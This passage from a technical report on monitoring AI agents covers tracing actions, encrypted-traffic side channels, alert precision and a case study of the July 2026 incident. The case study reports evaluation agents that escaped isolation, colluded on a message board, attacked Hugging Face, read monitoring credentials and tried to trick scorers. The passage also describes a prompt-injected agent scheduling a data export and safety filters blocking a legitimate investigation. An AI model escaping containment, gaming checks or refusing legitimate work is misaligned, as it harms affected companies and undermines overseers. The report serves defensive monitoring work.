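In the single-machine version of the invoice example, the mark would reach cron and the export script just as label 58 does. The company would learn that the export came from the assistant, but not which conversation it came from. The company would also have no record of the connection to the storage service, because the tool covers ordinary files and process events but not sockets, pipes or files that a program maps into its memory.

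The test of this method used a prepared script that wrote a file and renamed it. An unrelated program on the same machine then read the file. The mark survived the renaming and reached the second program, but Langfuse, which traces applications, recorded nothing after the agent's own part. The researchers ran the test 30 times for each of two versions of the tool on two types of machine, and all 120 runs gave the expected result. This is good evidence that the rules work as written, but because every run used the same script, the test doesn't show how often the rules would mark something wrongly on a busy server.

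Marks on files can also disappear. The kernel keeps them in memory with its working information about each file, so a reboot erases them and a memory shortage can too. Cron's schedule is stored on disk, so if the machine restarted at 11 p.m., the export would still run at midnight, but without a mark.

### Across nodes and through a shared database

In the original invoice example, the assistant runs on Kubernetes, and kernel labels fail at step 7 because the client in pod A sends its request to the API server, which normally runs on another machine with its own kernel. The label stays in the memory of pod A's node. The control plane stores the CronJob in the cluster's data store and creates pod D at midnight, perhaps on a third machine. Neither *AgentLoupe* nor *Agent-Warden* describes a way to carry labels from one machine to another.

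Trace identifiers can cross machines, because programs send them along with their requests. The eBPF-based recorder from OpenTelemetry can add one to a request even if the application's developers did not. OpenTelemetry's *Distributed traces with OBI* lists the conditions:

- An operator has to switch this function on for outgoing network requests.
- If the application has already added an identifier, the recorder uses that one.
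- With encrypted HTTP traffic, the recorder generally can't change the headers, so it places the identifier in the network packets. Only services with the same recorder can read it there.
- Proxies and load balancers that handle individual requests break this connection, because they discard the original packets and send new ones.

The last condition matters for the invoice company because Pod A reaches the tool server through the gateway, and an identifier in the packets would not get past it. Programs written in Go are an exception, since the recorder can add the identifier to their headers before encryption. Adding it this way requires broad privileges on the node, and some kernel security settings forbid it.

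A shared database causes a different problem because the kernel does not distinguish between rows. Suppose the agent had added a row to a table of scheduled reports instead of creating a CronJob, and another program read that table each night. The database server handles requests from many programs and writes all their rows to the same few files, so a kernel label would end up on every reader of the database or only on the wrong ones, depending on the rules.

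*Retrofitting Applications with Provenance-Based Security Monitoring* (2016) dealt with this problem in web applications, where different users' requests can share one database connection. Its system follows each request through the web server and determines from the query which tables and columns the request used. It does not track individual rows, because that would require changes to the database software. For the invoice company, such a record would narrow the search to programs that used the table of scheduled reports. Finding the right row would require the agent program to write an identifier, such as the trace ID, into that row.

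Servers that belong to someone else are even harder to monitor. Wong and Chen point out that if the assistant calls an MCP tool server at another company, local records can establish that the call took place, but not what the server did with it.

### Joining the records by hand

The invoice company can still trace the nightly export back to the employee's question. It has to start from the export and work backwards, using values that happen to appear in more than one record:

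| Link | What the two records share | How the link could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| From the write in the storage service to pod D | The service account, and the time | Other pods may use the same account |
| From pod D to the CronJob | The name overdue-export, with which the pod's name begins | Someone may have replaced the job with another of the same name |
| From the CronJob to the client in pod A | The job's name, the address 10.0.3.17, and times a fraction of a second apart | The API server may log a proxy's address instead |
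| From the client to the model's response | The full command | Another conversation may have asked for the same command |
| From the response to the employee's question | The conversation's ID in the trace | The application supplied this ID itself |

Three of these links depend on a name or a command, much like AgentSight's comparison of arguments. The name overdue-export doesn't change, so it connects pod D to the CronJob just as well after a week as after a second. A distinctive name is therefore a better link than a narrow time window, but a job with a common name like "backup" would be much harder to trace.

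The table also assumes that the company had already turned on optional logging of reads and writes at the cloud provider and of full text at the gateway. Without the full text, the fourth link would depend on timing alone.

### From the response to the text that prompted it

A complete chain traces the export back to the response in which the model requested it and to the surrounding conversation. The company would probably also want to know whether the model was acting on the employee's question or on a sentence in an invoice's comment field. Both texts were in the prompt, so their presence there doesn't show which one the model acted on.

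*Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system for running agents. The system's records link a model call to the tool call and system operations that followed, but the paper explicitly does not claim that the user's intention caused them. It contrasts this approach with AttriGuard, a tool that replays parts of a run under changed conditions to infer whether a tool call came from the user's request or from untrusted text.

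The invoice company could run a similar test by sending the model the same conversation 20 times with the comment field and 20 times without it. If the model's output included the export request in 14 of the runs with the comment and none of the runs without it, the comment would be the likely cause. Repetition is necessary because a model's output can vary each time it receives the same prompt.

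Replaying long histories takes a lot of computation, so Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) developed a method that needs less and measured its accuracy in *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*. They collected 1,396 questions about recorded agent runs, each with one earlier step as the correct answer. Different questions about the same action can have different answers. When an agent cancels a flight, for example, the reason for the cancellation may come from a company policy, while the reservation number comes from the customer's message.

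The method doesn't need access to the model that acted. Three small open-weight models rank the earlier steps by how strongly each one affects the choice between the real action and an alternative, and by how relevant it is to the question. If the three disagree about the top step, another language model chooses among their candidates. The method found the correct step for 64.5% of the questions, compared with 60.4% for the best frontier model tested.

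These figures cover only the step from an action back to the text before it, and the method uses the visible conversation without any system calls. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of this research, finds that existing systems handle separate parts of the problem and rarely combine them, particularly when several agents are involved. Errors would compound along a full chain. If each of the five links in the table were correct 95% of the time, the last step were correct 64.5% of the time, and errors were independent, the whole chain would be correct about 50% of the time (0.95⁵ × 0.645).

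## What encrypted traffic and resource use reveal without the content

An observer who can't read prompts, responses or commands can still learn a good deal from encrypted traffic and machines' resource use. The invoice company's security team could use this information to find unregistered agents, and a stranger on the same network could use it to guess what an employee asked.

### What counts as metadata

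Metadata here means what an observer can record about encrypted traffic without decrypting it:

- **Destination:** the IP address and port of the other endpoint. Many services share the addresses of a content-delivery network, so an address may not identify the service.
- **Name lookups:** before a program connects to a service, it usually asks a DNS server for the address that belongs to the service's name. The company's own DNS server can log these questions.
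- **Packet sizes, timing and volume:** the length of each packet, the gaps between packets, and the total number of bytes in each direction.
- **TLS fingerprint:** a short code for the TLS library that opened the connection.

A TLS fingerprint comes from the first message of a connection, in which the client lists the encryption methods and extensions it supports. Libraries send different lists, so a hash of the list usually identifies the library. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), a paper on fingerprinting autonomous web agents, cites two such schemes, JA3 and JA4. JA3 hashes the list in the order the client sent it, while JA4 sorts it first because some browsers shuffle the order.

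A TLS fingerprint alone can't identify an agent, because an agent and a backup script that use the same Python library will normally have the same fingerprint. A fingerprint is more useful when it contradicts something the operator knows. If pod B should contain only a Go program, a Python fingerprint from pod B's address means something else is running there.

In the invoice example, the nightly export would barely affect traffic volume, since the 41 rows are only about 13 kilobytes of text. Its destination and regular midnight timing would be more noticeable.

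### Why streamed text leaks

Encryption hides what a message says but not how long it is. As McDonald and Bar Or (2025) explain in *Whisper Leak*, the usual TLS ciphers add a constant C to the length of the text:

`size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C`

Encryption leaves packet sizes visible. This matters little when a server sends an answer all at once, but when it streams the answer one token at a time, each packet's size reveals the length of a token.

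Suppose the invoice assistant answers "Two invoices are overdue." and each word, including the space before it, is one token. Each packet carries one token plus 120 bytes of overhead. An observer records packets of 123, 129, 124, 128 and 121 bytes, subtracts 120 from each, and gets token lengths of 3, 9, 4, 8 and 1. The last token is almost certainly a punctuation mark, because even the word "a" takes up two characters with its space.

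The lengths rule out most sentences, but they don't determine the exact one. "The customer has arrived." has the same five lengths. A longer answer narrows the possibilities further because more lengths have to fit together.

The table shows what three defences would do to the example.

| Defence | Packet sizes | Total bytes | What an observer can still measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 123, 129, 124, 128, 121 | 625 | The length of each token and the gaps between them |
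| Random padding of 0–15 bytes | 134, 131, 138, 133, 130 | 666 | Rough lengths, the number of tokens, the gaps |
| Padding the text to 32 bytes | 152, 152, 152, 152, 152 | 760 | The number of tokens and the gaps |
| Sending five tokens together | 145 | 145 | The total length |

Random padding adds only 7% to the traffic here, and with it a 134-byte packet could contain a token of 1 to 14 characters. Padding to a fixed size adds 22% and hides token lengths completely if no token is longer than 32 bytes, but neither method changes the timing of the packets.

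Batching saves bandwidth but delays the text. At 80 tokens a second, the first token of a batch of five waits 50 milliseconds for the other four. A client can also ask for an unstreamed response, so that an observer sees only its total size and total time. This would cause little delay when the agent program expects a tool call, because it has to receive the whole call anyway.

### From packet sizes to sentences and topics

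Guessing words from their lengths is hard because many words have the same length. In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) count at least 880 English nouns with four letters and 905 with five, so a sentence missing one of each has about 800,000 possible solutions. To narrow them down, they trained language models to translate sequences of token lengths into text.

One model reconstructed the start of each response, because assistants tend to open with stock phrases. A second reconstructed the rest, using the previous reconstructed sentence as additional input. Both were trained on a public collection of GPT-4 responses, so they learned the writing style of the assistant under attack.

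The attack accurately reconstructed the first segment, roughly the first sentence, of 29% of responses and inferred its topic in 55%. For whole responses, Weiss and colleagues report rates of 5.5% and 38%.

They also set a generous threshold for a correct topic, counting an attempt as successful if its similarity score exceeded 0.5. One attempt that scored 0.53 turned a sentence about foods that help with "mental focus and productivity" into one about "weight loss and inflammation". An eavesdropper would have learned that the answer was about food and health, but not what the user wanted to know.

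For the main test, the researchers calculated token lengths from the text of 10,000 responses. They also ran the attack on captured traffic from ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, so the leak existed in real products at the time. Cloudflare soon began adding random padding to its streamed responses.

McDonald and Bar Or tried only to decide whether a conversation was about one chosen topic, which is easier than recovering its text and makes their attack harder to prevent. They asked each of 28 models about the legality of money laundering in 100 phrasings, sending each phrasing 100 times, and also sent up to 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted responses and kept 20 of the phrasings for testing.

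They scored the classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100% if every conversation about the topic ranks above all the others. They write that scores exceeded 98% for 17 models, but their results table shows only 12 above 98% and 17 above 97%. Scores were between 82% and 84% for Google's Gemini models, and between 71% and 78% for Amazon's Nova models.

McDonald and Bar Or project that, for 17 models, an eavesdropper could find 5–20% of the conversations on a target topic without a false alarm when there are 10,000 other conversations for each one on the topic. This is an extrapolation, and even if none of the 11,716 unrelated questions had produced a false alarm, the true rate could still be about one in 3,900. False alarms matter most when the target is rare, as the section on alerts explains.

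The choice of questions also limits what the result shows. Most of the 100 phrasings ask nearly the same thing, such as whether money laundering is a crime, so the answers were probably alike. The test doesn't show whether the classifier would recognise a long conversation in which someone discusses a suspicious payment without using the words "money laundering".

The defences helped less than the invoice example might suggest. Random padding lowered the score for a Microsoft-hosted GPT-4o mini model from 97.5% to 92.9%. Simulated batches of five tokens removed most of the risk for most tested models, but the score for GPT-4o mini from OpenAI fell only from 98.2% to 94.8%. Inserting fake packets lowered that model's score from 98.1% to 93.3% and typically doubled or tripled the traffic. Gemini 1.5 Flash already sent about 55 tokens at a time, and its score was still 83.5%.

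McDonald and Bar Or collected their data before OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft introduced fixes between August and October 2025, so the published scores describe those services before the fixes. They think padding probably makes the attack impractical with current methods, but they expect methods to improve.

### Recognising an agent or a model by its traffic

Agents leave more distinctive traffic patterns than chatbots because their tools take time and return data of different sizes. When an agent generates an image, for example, the traffic shows a short text, a pause and then a large burst. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentPrint, a system that uses such patterns to identify which agent a person is using.

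The researchers tested AgentPrint on 50 popular GPTs, which are customised versions of ChatGPT. Scripts controlled a browser, sent each GPT about 150 prompts designed to trigger its main functions, and recorded the traffic. AgentPrint divides each recording into 1,800 time windows and counts the packets and bytes in each direction. A neural network then classifies these counts.

AgentPrint reached an F1 score of 0.866 out of 1. F1 combines precision with recall (the share of true cases found). In that test, the observer recorded all of the browser's traffic, including images and pages from other sites, and users visited only the 50 known agents. When the observer recorded only the traffic with ChatGPT and users also visited other agents, the score was 0.812.

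Zhang and colleagues then asked whether an observer could infer a person's occupation from the agents they use. For simulated users in occupations where language models are most useful, the right category was among the top three guesses 73.9% of the time, compared with about 25% for random guessing. The figure was 69.1% for 49 real people, but they reported which agents they preferred rather than having their traffic captured.

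In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) tried to identify AI models from their encrypted traffic. They sent 60 prompts to each of 10 models, 100 times each, and trained a classifier on 168 features of the traffic. They report a balanced accuracy of 97.7% in the abstract but 95.7% in the detailed results. Balanced accuracy is the share of each model's traffic that the classifier labels correctly, averaged across the models, so guessing would score 10%.

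Although the paper is about cloud systems, the researchers ran these models on their own server, and all were fairly small, with about 3 to 15 billion parameters. Adding instructions around the prompts without changing their meaning lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 69.5%. Doubling the number of candidate models to 20 lowered it only to 92.2%.

The most useful features described bursts, which are runs of packets in one direction. Bursts depend on both the model and how the server splits text into messages, so Pouryousef and colleagues interpret the result as a fingerprint of the whole serving system. The fingerprint might change if a provider moved the same model to new hardware or changed its streaming software, which makes it weak evidence of the model's identity.

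The researchers also tested systems of several agents working on one task. With traffic from all the agents, a classifier identified which of ten types of task they were doing about 85% of the time. With traffic from only one agent, accuracy was 66.5% or 78%, depending on how the agents were organised. When the researchers trained the classifier on one form of organisation and tested it on the other, accuracy fell from 83% to 52%.

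### From scripted tests to a live network

Scripts generated the traffic in all these experiments, and the researchers knew where each conversation began and ended. Zhang and colleagues also assumed that a person used one agent at a time and did nothing else online. On a live network, an observer would first have to separate a conversation from the other traffic.

The invoice company's gateway makes this harder. Anyone outside the cluster sees all model calls coming from the gateway's address, and responses to several employees may share one encrypted connection, with their packets interleaved. None of the reported figures measure how well the methods work when packets are interleaved in this way. An observer inside the cluster, between pod A and the gateway, has a clearer view.

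A classifier can also go out of date as providers change their models, servers and padding. The drops in accuracy after small changes to prompts or to how agents are organised suggest that this could happen quickly. An eavesdropper can collect new training data by paying for the same service, so the attack remains possible but is expensive to maintain.

The experiments show that encrypted traffic still reveals information, in several cases using real commercial services. They don't establish how often an internet provider watching thousands of households would guess correctly. A company with sensitive conversations should probably assume that topics can leak, and turn off streaming where nobody is waiting to read the text.

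### Finding unregistered agents

A defender who looks for unregistered agents has an easier job than an eavesdropper. The invoice company doesn't need to know what an agent is discussing, only that a program is contacting a model service without permission. It also controls its own DNS server and keeps a list of approved agents. A basic search would work like this:

1. Collect the name lookups and outgoing connections of every pod and laptop.
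2. Compare the names with a list of known model services.
3. Remove the connections that belong to registered agents.
4. Find the process behind each remaining connection and ask its owner about it.

Canale and Soulis have published a catalogue for the second step, with 184 entries for model services. But a relay with an unremarkable name that no list contains can forward requests to a model. A model running on the laptop itself causes no outside traffic, and the company's network doesn't carry the traffic of laptops used elsewhere.

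The fourth step requires records from the machine itself. Canale and Soulis argue that keeping a remote connection open and running commands isn't enough to identify a process as an AI agent, because every agent has a "behavioural twin", the same program connected to a service that isn't AI. A software installer, for instance, also downloads data and starts other programs.

The paper's test ran five times on one Windows workstation, with 12 synthetic agents, 3 other AI components and 9 ordinary workloads. Two rules based only on behaviour flagged every twin. The paper's own detector, which also checks which service a process is connected to, flagged none of the twins and found every agent in most of the runs. Twelve agents are too few to estimate an error rate, but the test supports the argument that a detector needs the identity of the service.

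Timing was the detector's main weakness. For providers behind a shared content-delivery network, the detector relies on names in the Windows DNS cache, which disappear after one to five minutes. An intermittent agent showed up in about one scan in three. If scans ran hourly and their results were independent, such an agent would escape all eight scans of a working day about 4% of the time. An agent on a fixed schedule could escape detection for far longer if it always ran between scans.

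A log on the company's DNS server avoids this problem because it keeps each lookup after the cache has dropped it. The log also shows which employees use AI services and when, which puts the company in a similar position to an eavesdropper, though with a better reason to look. Canale and Soulis's detector shows the user a notice and records that the user has acknowledged it, without reading content or blocking anything.

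### What accelerators, memory and power add

The resource use of machines that run models is a second kind of evidence. Neural networks usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which are suited to their arithmetic. *Beyond Microservices* lists measurements that ordinary monitoring lacks, including GPU memory bandwidth use, GPU computation time, time to first token and tokens per second.

These figures help explain a slow answer. If the time until the first token rises while the GPU is busy, requests may be waiting in a queue. If the GPU is idle, the cause is probably elsewhere.

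Memory use can be a poor guide to workload. The inference server vLLM normally reserves most of a GPU's memory when it starts, so the figure hardly changes between one user and a hundred. Power use follows the workload more closely. A meter in the data centre can measure it independently of any software on the machine, but a meter for a whole rack can't separate the power used by each customer who shares it.

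Even operators with full access to their own systems find such signals hard to interpret. *Beyond Microservices* tested 24 methods of finding the source of four types of fault deliberately introduced in a cluster with eight GPUs. Methods that combined several kinds of data did best. Those based on metrics alone worked for only some faults, and those based on traces mostly failed. The task was to locate faults rather than identify a workload's purpose, but the methods used much more information than a cloud provider normally has.

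### What a cloud provider can infer

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim, Fist and colleagues, argues that cloud providers could help governments oversee AI development. It says that providers already hold enough non-confidential information to estimate how much computation a customer has used and whether it went into training or inference. Its case study was a US executive order on AI that President Trump revoked in January 2025, but the technical idea doesn't depend on that order.

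The amount of computation is the easier of the two to estimate. Suppose a customer rents 1,000 accelerators for 30 days, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and keeps them 40% busy. The total is:

`1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁴ operations`

The provider knows the first, second and last numbers from its bill. If it knows only that utilisation was between 20% and 60%, the estimate ranges from 0.5 × 10²⁴ to 1.6 × 10²⁴.

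Training and inference also tend to use machines differently:

| Signal | Large training run | Answering users' requests |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator use and power | High for days or weeks, with a regular rhythm | Rises and falls with demand |
| Traffic between machines | Heavy at every training step | Light if the model fits on one machine |
| Traffic with the internet | Little once the data has arrived | Many requests and streamed responses |
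| Storage | Large copies of the model at intervals | Mostly reading, when the server starts |

Training a model across several machines can produce much more network traffic than serving one to users. Machines that each train a copy of a 7-billion-parameter model have to combine about 14 gigabytes of gradients at every step, at two bytes per gradient. A server that streams 80 tokens a second to each of 1,000 users, with one 125-byte packet per token, sends about 10 megabytes a second.

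The patterns of training and inference overlap in practice. A company that runs a model over millions of stored documents can keep its accelerators as busy as a training run would. Reinforcement learning alternates between generating text and updating the model, so it shows both patterns. A small training run may stay on one machine, where the accelerators exchange data over internal links that the provider's network meters don't cover. Before relying on a classifier that works on large, typical workloads, a regulator would need evidence that it also works on these cases.

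Encrypted traffic and resource use don't reveal what an AI system is being used for. A server uses about the same power whether it writes invoice reminders or fraudulent emails of the same length. Resource use during training doesn't show whether the text came from medical journals or stolen messages. A provider might learn more from the customer's name, contract or stated use, but it would be relying on what the customer told it.

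### What confidential computing hides

A cloud provider controls the host beneath a customer's virtual machine and can ordinarily read the virtual machine's memory. Confidential computing prevents this by having the processor encrypt the memory with keys that the host can't obtain. A compatible accelerator also protects the data it receives. The customer can check this set-up through attestation, which the section on checking models explains.

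For a company that hosts its own model, this hides the prompts, responses and weights in memory from the provider and prevents it from inspecting processes inside the virtual machine. Accelerators may also not expose detailed performance counters in this mode, because the counters can leak information. A provider that used them to estimate utilisation or recognise training would have to rely on coarser signals.

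The provider still has to allocate processors, supply electricity and carry traffic. It knows how many accelerators the customer rented and for how long, and it can record their power use, the addresses they contacted and the volume of data they sent. Encrypting memory does not change the size or timing of packets, so streamed responses from a confidential machine need the same padding or batching as those from any other machine.

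## From recorded signals to an alert that someone acts on

Recording an action doesn't stop it. In the invoice example, the kernel recorder stores the start of kubectl at 14:02, and the first export runs at midnight. The company has just under ten hours to prevent the export, and four steps have to succeed in that time:

1. **Recording:** the kernel recorder stores the event.
2. **Detecting:** a program picks out the event as suspicious and raises an alert.
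3. **Ranking:** an analyst or a program decides which of the waiting alerts comes first.
4. **Responding:** someone with the authority to do so, or a program, suspends the CronJob.

If any step fails, the customers' data leaves the company, but the remedy depends on which step failed. More sensors won't help a company whose analysts never open the alert. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's monitoring tool had raised an alert about agents in the same evaluation. Staff investigated the alert and let the evaluation continue.

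### Rules, baselines and models that read logs

A fixed rule compares each event with a condition that someone wrote in advance, as Falco and Tetragon do with kernel events. Rules take little compute, and an analyst can read a rule to see why it raised an alert. They typically fail by missing events, because a rule covers only what its author thought of. A rule that alerts when kubectl starts in pod A would catch step 6. If a developer later replaced kubectl with a Python library, the rule would keep running but never match, and nobody would get an error message.

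A baseline is a description of normal behaviour calculated from past records, and the monitoring system raises an alert when behaviour departs from it. Suppose the assistant's account averages 40 requests a day to the API server, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 8. An operator might set the alert at three standard deviations above the average, or 40 + 3 × 8 = 64 requests. A busy month-end day with 90 requests would raise an alert, but the day the agent created the CronJob, with perhaps 41 requests, would not. A baseline of request types would do better here, because the account had never created a CronJob before.

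Baselines typically err by raising false alarms, because anything new is unusual and most new things in a company's software are harmless. Bad behaviour can also become part of the baseline. If the company recalculates the baseline from the past 30 days, the midnight export will count as normal after a month.

A language model can read a session's records and judge whether the actions fit the request, as the second model in AgentSight does. It typically errs by producing a plausible but wrong reading, which may also change from one run to the next. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) had to rely on such models when they examined the July intrusion for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, and they describe the AI agents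 that read them as "often-unreliable". Their classifier was so poor at separating attempts to trick the evaluation's scorer from attempts to tamper with logs that they merged the two categories. The investigation, including experiments, used about $400,000 in API credits.

A model that reads logs can also fail in ways that a rule cannot. An instruction planted in a log line can redirect it, as Podala Narasimha warns for agents in general. One precaution is to let the model raise an alert's priority but never close an alert. A model may also refuse the work. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company first sent its attack logs to leading models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines,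 which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

Operators usually choose the order of these methods based on cost. The two model calls in the invoice query used 6,163 tokens, so reading a million sessions of that size would take about 6.2 billion tokens. If a rule or baseline first selects about 1,000 sessions, the model reads only about 6.2 million tokens, but it never reads the sessions that weren't selected.

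### How many alerts are true

The precision of an alert is the share of alerts that are true. It depends on how good the detector is and on how rare harmful sessions are. Let b be the share of sessions that are harmful, d the detection rate (the share of harmful sessions that raise an alert) and f the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless sessions that raise one). True alerts make up b × d of all sessions, and false alerts make up (1 − b) × f, so:

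`precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)`

Suppose 10 sessions in a million are harmful, and a detector catches 95% of them with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%:

- True alerts: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- False alerts: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- Precision: 9.5 / 1,009.5 ≈ 0.94%

The company gets about 1,010 alerts, of which 9 or 10 are true. More than 99% of the alerts are false, even though the detector correctly classifies 99.9% of harmless sessions, because there are about 100,000 harmless sessions for every harmful one.

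Catching more of the harmful sessions would barely raise precision, which would be 0.99% even if the detector found all ten. To reach 50% precision, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about one in 105,000, roughly a hundredth of the assumed rate.

At ten minutes each, 1,010 alerts take one analyst 168 hours, or about a month of work. If the alerts arrive in random order, there is a 39% chance that the first 100 are all false alarms. An analyst who has just closed 100 false alarms will probably give the next alert less attention.

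The false-alarm rate also has to refer to the right unit. If a vendor quotes 0.1% per event and a harmless session contains 50 events, the chance of at least one false alarm in that session is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or 4.9%, assuming the errors are independent. A million such sessions would then produce about 49,000 sessions with false alarms, compared with 1,000 if the rate were 0.1% per session.

### When a second signal helps

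Combining two signals can greatly improve precision. Before any alert, the odds that a session is harmful are about 1 to 100,000. An alert multiplies those odds by d / f, which is 0.95 / 0.001 = 950, raising them to about 1 to 105, the same 0.94% precision as before. If a second, independent detector with the same rates also raises an alert, the odds are multiplied by 950 again, to about 9 to 1 in favour of harm, which is a precision of 90%.

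If the company investigates only sessions that both detectors flag, it investigates 10 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 9 harmful sessions and 999,990 × 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 1 harmless one. An analyst has 10 alerts to read instead of 1,010, but the company misses about one harmful session on average, compared with half of one for a single detector. If the company investigated every session flagged by either detector, it would catch nearly all ten harmful ones but have about 2,000 false alarms.

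Multiplying the odds twice is valid only if the detectors' errors are independent, and often they aren't. The table shows what happens when a false alarm from one detector makes a false alarm from the other more likely, assuming that together they still catch 9 of the 10 harmful sessions.

| Chance that detector B also raises a false alarm when detector A has | False alarms from both | Precision |
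|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | 1 | 90% |
| 1% | 10 | 47% |
| 20% | 200 | 4% |
| 100% (B always repeats A's mistakes) | 1,000 | 0.9% |

Suppose a manager makes a legitimate request to the invoice assistant for a weekly report. The assistant starts kubectl and creates a CronJob, and a new pod then connects to a storage service. A kernel rule, a baseline on the audit log and a baseline on network traffic may all raise alerts. The records are independent in that the assistant wrote none of them, but their false alarms are still correlated because the same request can trigger them all.

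A second signal is better if the same harmless event would not trigger it. For the CronJob, the monitor could check whether anyone in the conversation had asked for something recurring. The manager's request would pass this check, but the employee's question about overdue invoices would not. The check requires the prompt and a reliable link between the prompt and the command.

### A test on faults in an LLM service

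*Beyond Microservices*, which tested ways to find the cause of a fault, supports combining sources, although it dealt with breakdowns and not with harmful agents. Root-cause analysis begins after an alert, when engineers know that a service is slow or broken but not which part is responsible. *Beyond Microservices* describes how many automated methods work:

1. Collect the measurements, logs or traces from a period around the failure.
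2. Build a graph of how the components or measurements affect one another.
3. Score each node in the graph by how well it would explain the failure.
4. Give the engineer the most likely causes first.

The researchers tried 24 methods on their four types of fault. Twenty used only metrics, two used traces, and two combined several sources. The methods that combined sources did best, and the trace-based ones mostly failed.

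A plausible reason traces failed is that these methods were designed for applications in which each request passes through many services and leaves one trace, whereas most of the work of inference happens inside a single service.

The result fits the arithmetic above, since an error in a driver's log and a drop in GPU activity share fewer harmless causes than two measurements of the same GPU. But two combined methods on one cluster are too few to show that combining sources is always better.

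The value of a good ranking lies in the time it saves. Availability, the share of time a service works, depends on the mean time between failures (MTBF) and the mean time to repair (MTTR):

`availability = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)`

If a service fails every 720 hours and takes 4 hours to repair, its availability is 99.4%. Cutting the repair time to one hour raises this to 99.9%, even if failures are just as frequent. The time it takes to stop a harmful agent matters even more, because the damage can grow while engineers investigate.

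### Which alert first, and what to do about it

Alerts should be ranked by the potential loss as well as the probability that they are true. Suppose one alert is 40% likely to be true and concerns a mistake that would cost €500, while another is 2% likely to be true and concerns a data leak that would cost €50,000. The expected losses are €200 and €1,000, so the less likely alert should come first. Timing also matters, since an alert about the CronJob is much more useful at 15:00 than the next morning.

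The response should also depend on how likely an alert is to be true. Only 0.94% of the alerts from the company's detector are true, so automatically stopping every flagged session would interrupt about 1,000 harmless sessions to stop 9 or 10 harmful ones. That is too many if stopping a session means killing an agent program that other employees are using, but it might be acceptable if it only means suspending a new CronJob until the employee confirms it. Operators can therefore let unreliable alerts trigger responses that are easy to undo.

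Podala Narasimha proposes several responses that don't need an analyst, including limits on how fast an agent may act, caps on its budget, and circuit breakers that halt it when something goes wrong. These should work well against an agent that restarts a service in an endless loop. They wouldn't catch the CronJob, because creating it took only one small request.

### The warnings at OpenAI

The agents in the July intrusion were taking part in ExploitGym, an internal test of their cybersecurity skills. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, and it intended to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents nevertheless communicated on an improvised message board and that about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

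In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes the following signals and responses:

| Date in 2026 | Signal | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The information did not reach the leaders who handled the July 5 incident in a form that made its significance clear |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual network activity | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
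| July 5 | Monitoring raised an alert after an internal software service failed | Responders found that agents had compromised the service, took it offline and rebuilt it; cyber evaluations resumed on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion by an unknown AI agent | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
| July 19, 12:03 UTC | A monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual API calls involving internal accounts | Responders investigated and began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37 |
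| July 20 | Credentials in files used by the agents matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced | OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion and informed Hugging Face |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had both missed warning signs and failed to act on them. The June 27 alert is a clear case of failing to act, because the tool recorded and detected the activity and the responders correctly identified the evaluation and the message board behind it.

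OpenAI doesn't explain why staff saw no need to stop the run. One possible reason is that ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so an alert about attack-like behaviour has an innocent explanation. An operator who runs such tests needs to decide beforehand which behaviour is outside the test, because the usual signs of an attack will be present even when the test is going as planned.

Rarity is not a good explanation. In the experiments that began on July 8, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them, more than 1%, joined the main message board. The rate in the earlier example was 0.001%. At a rate of 1.2%, the same detector would have a precision of about 92%.

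Information was also lost between one alert and the next. Responders knew about the message board on June 27, but according to OpenAI, the leaders handling the July 5 incident were unaware of it. They dealt with a compromised service and fixed the weaknesses they knew about. The agents had internet access again on July 8, one day after the evaluations resumed.

The July 19 alert concerned a separate set of actions against OpenAI's systems, six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face ended. OpenAI might have taken longer to discover its role in that intrusion if its agents had stopped after July 13. The first attempts to stop the runs came 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. The sensors might then no longer have been an independent source of information, although OpenAI doesn't report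 that anyone interfered with them.

Investigators linked the two incidents on July 20 by looking for values that appeared in both sets of records, much as the invoice company would. Besides the matching credentials, Hugging Face had found an outside account that OpenAI had also identified and the name of an OpenAI server. Neither company could have made this link from its own records alone.

All three of OpenAI's alerts came on weekends, which the technical report doesn't mention. The timing is a reason to ask who was on call and what they were allowed to stop.

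### Hugging Face's signals

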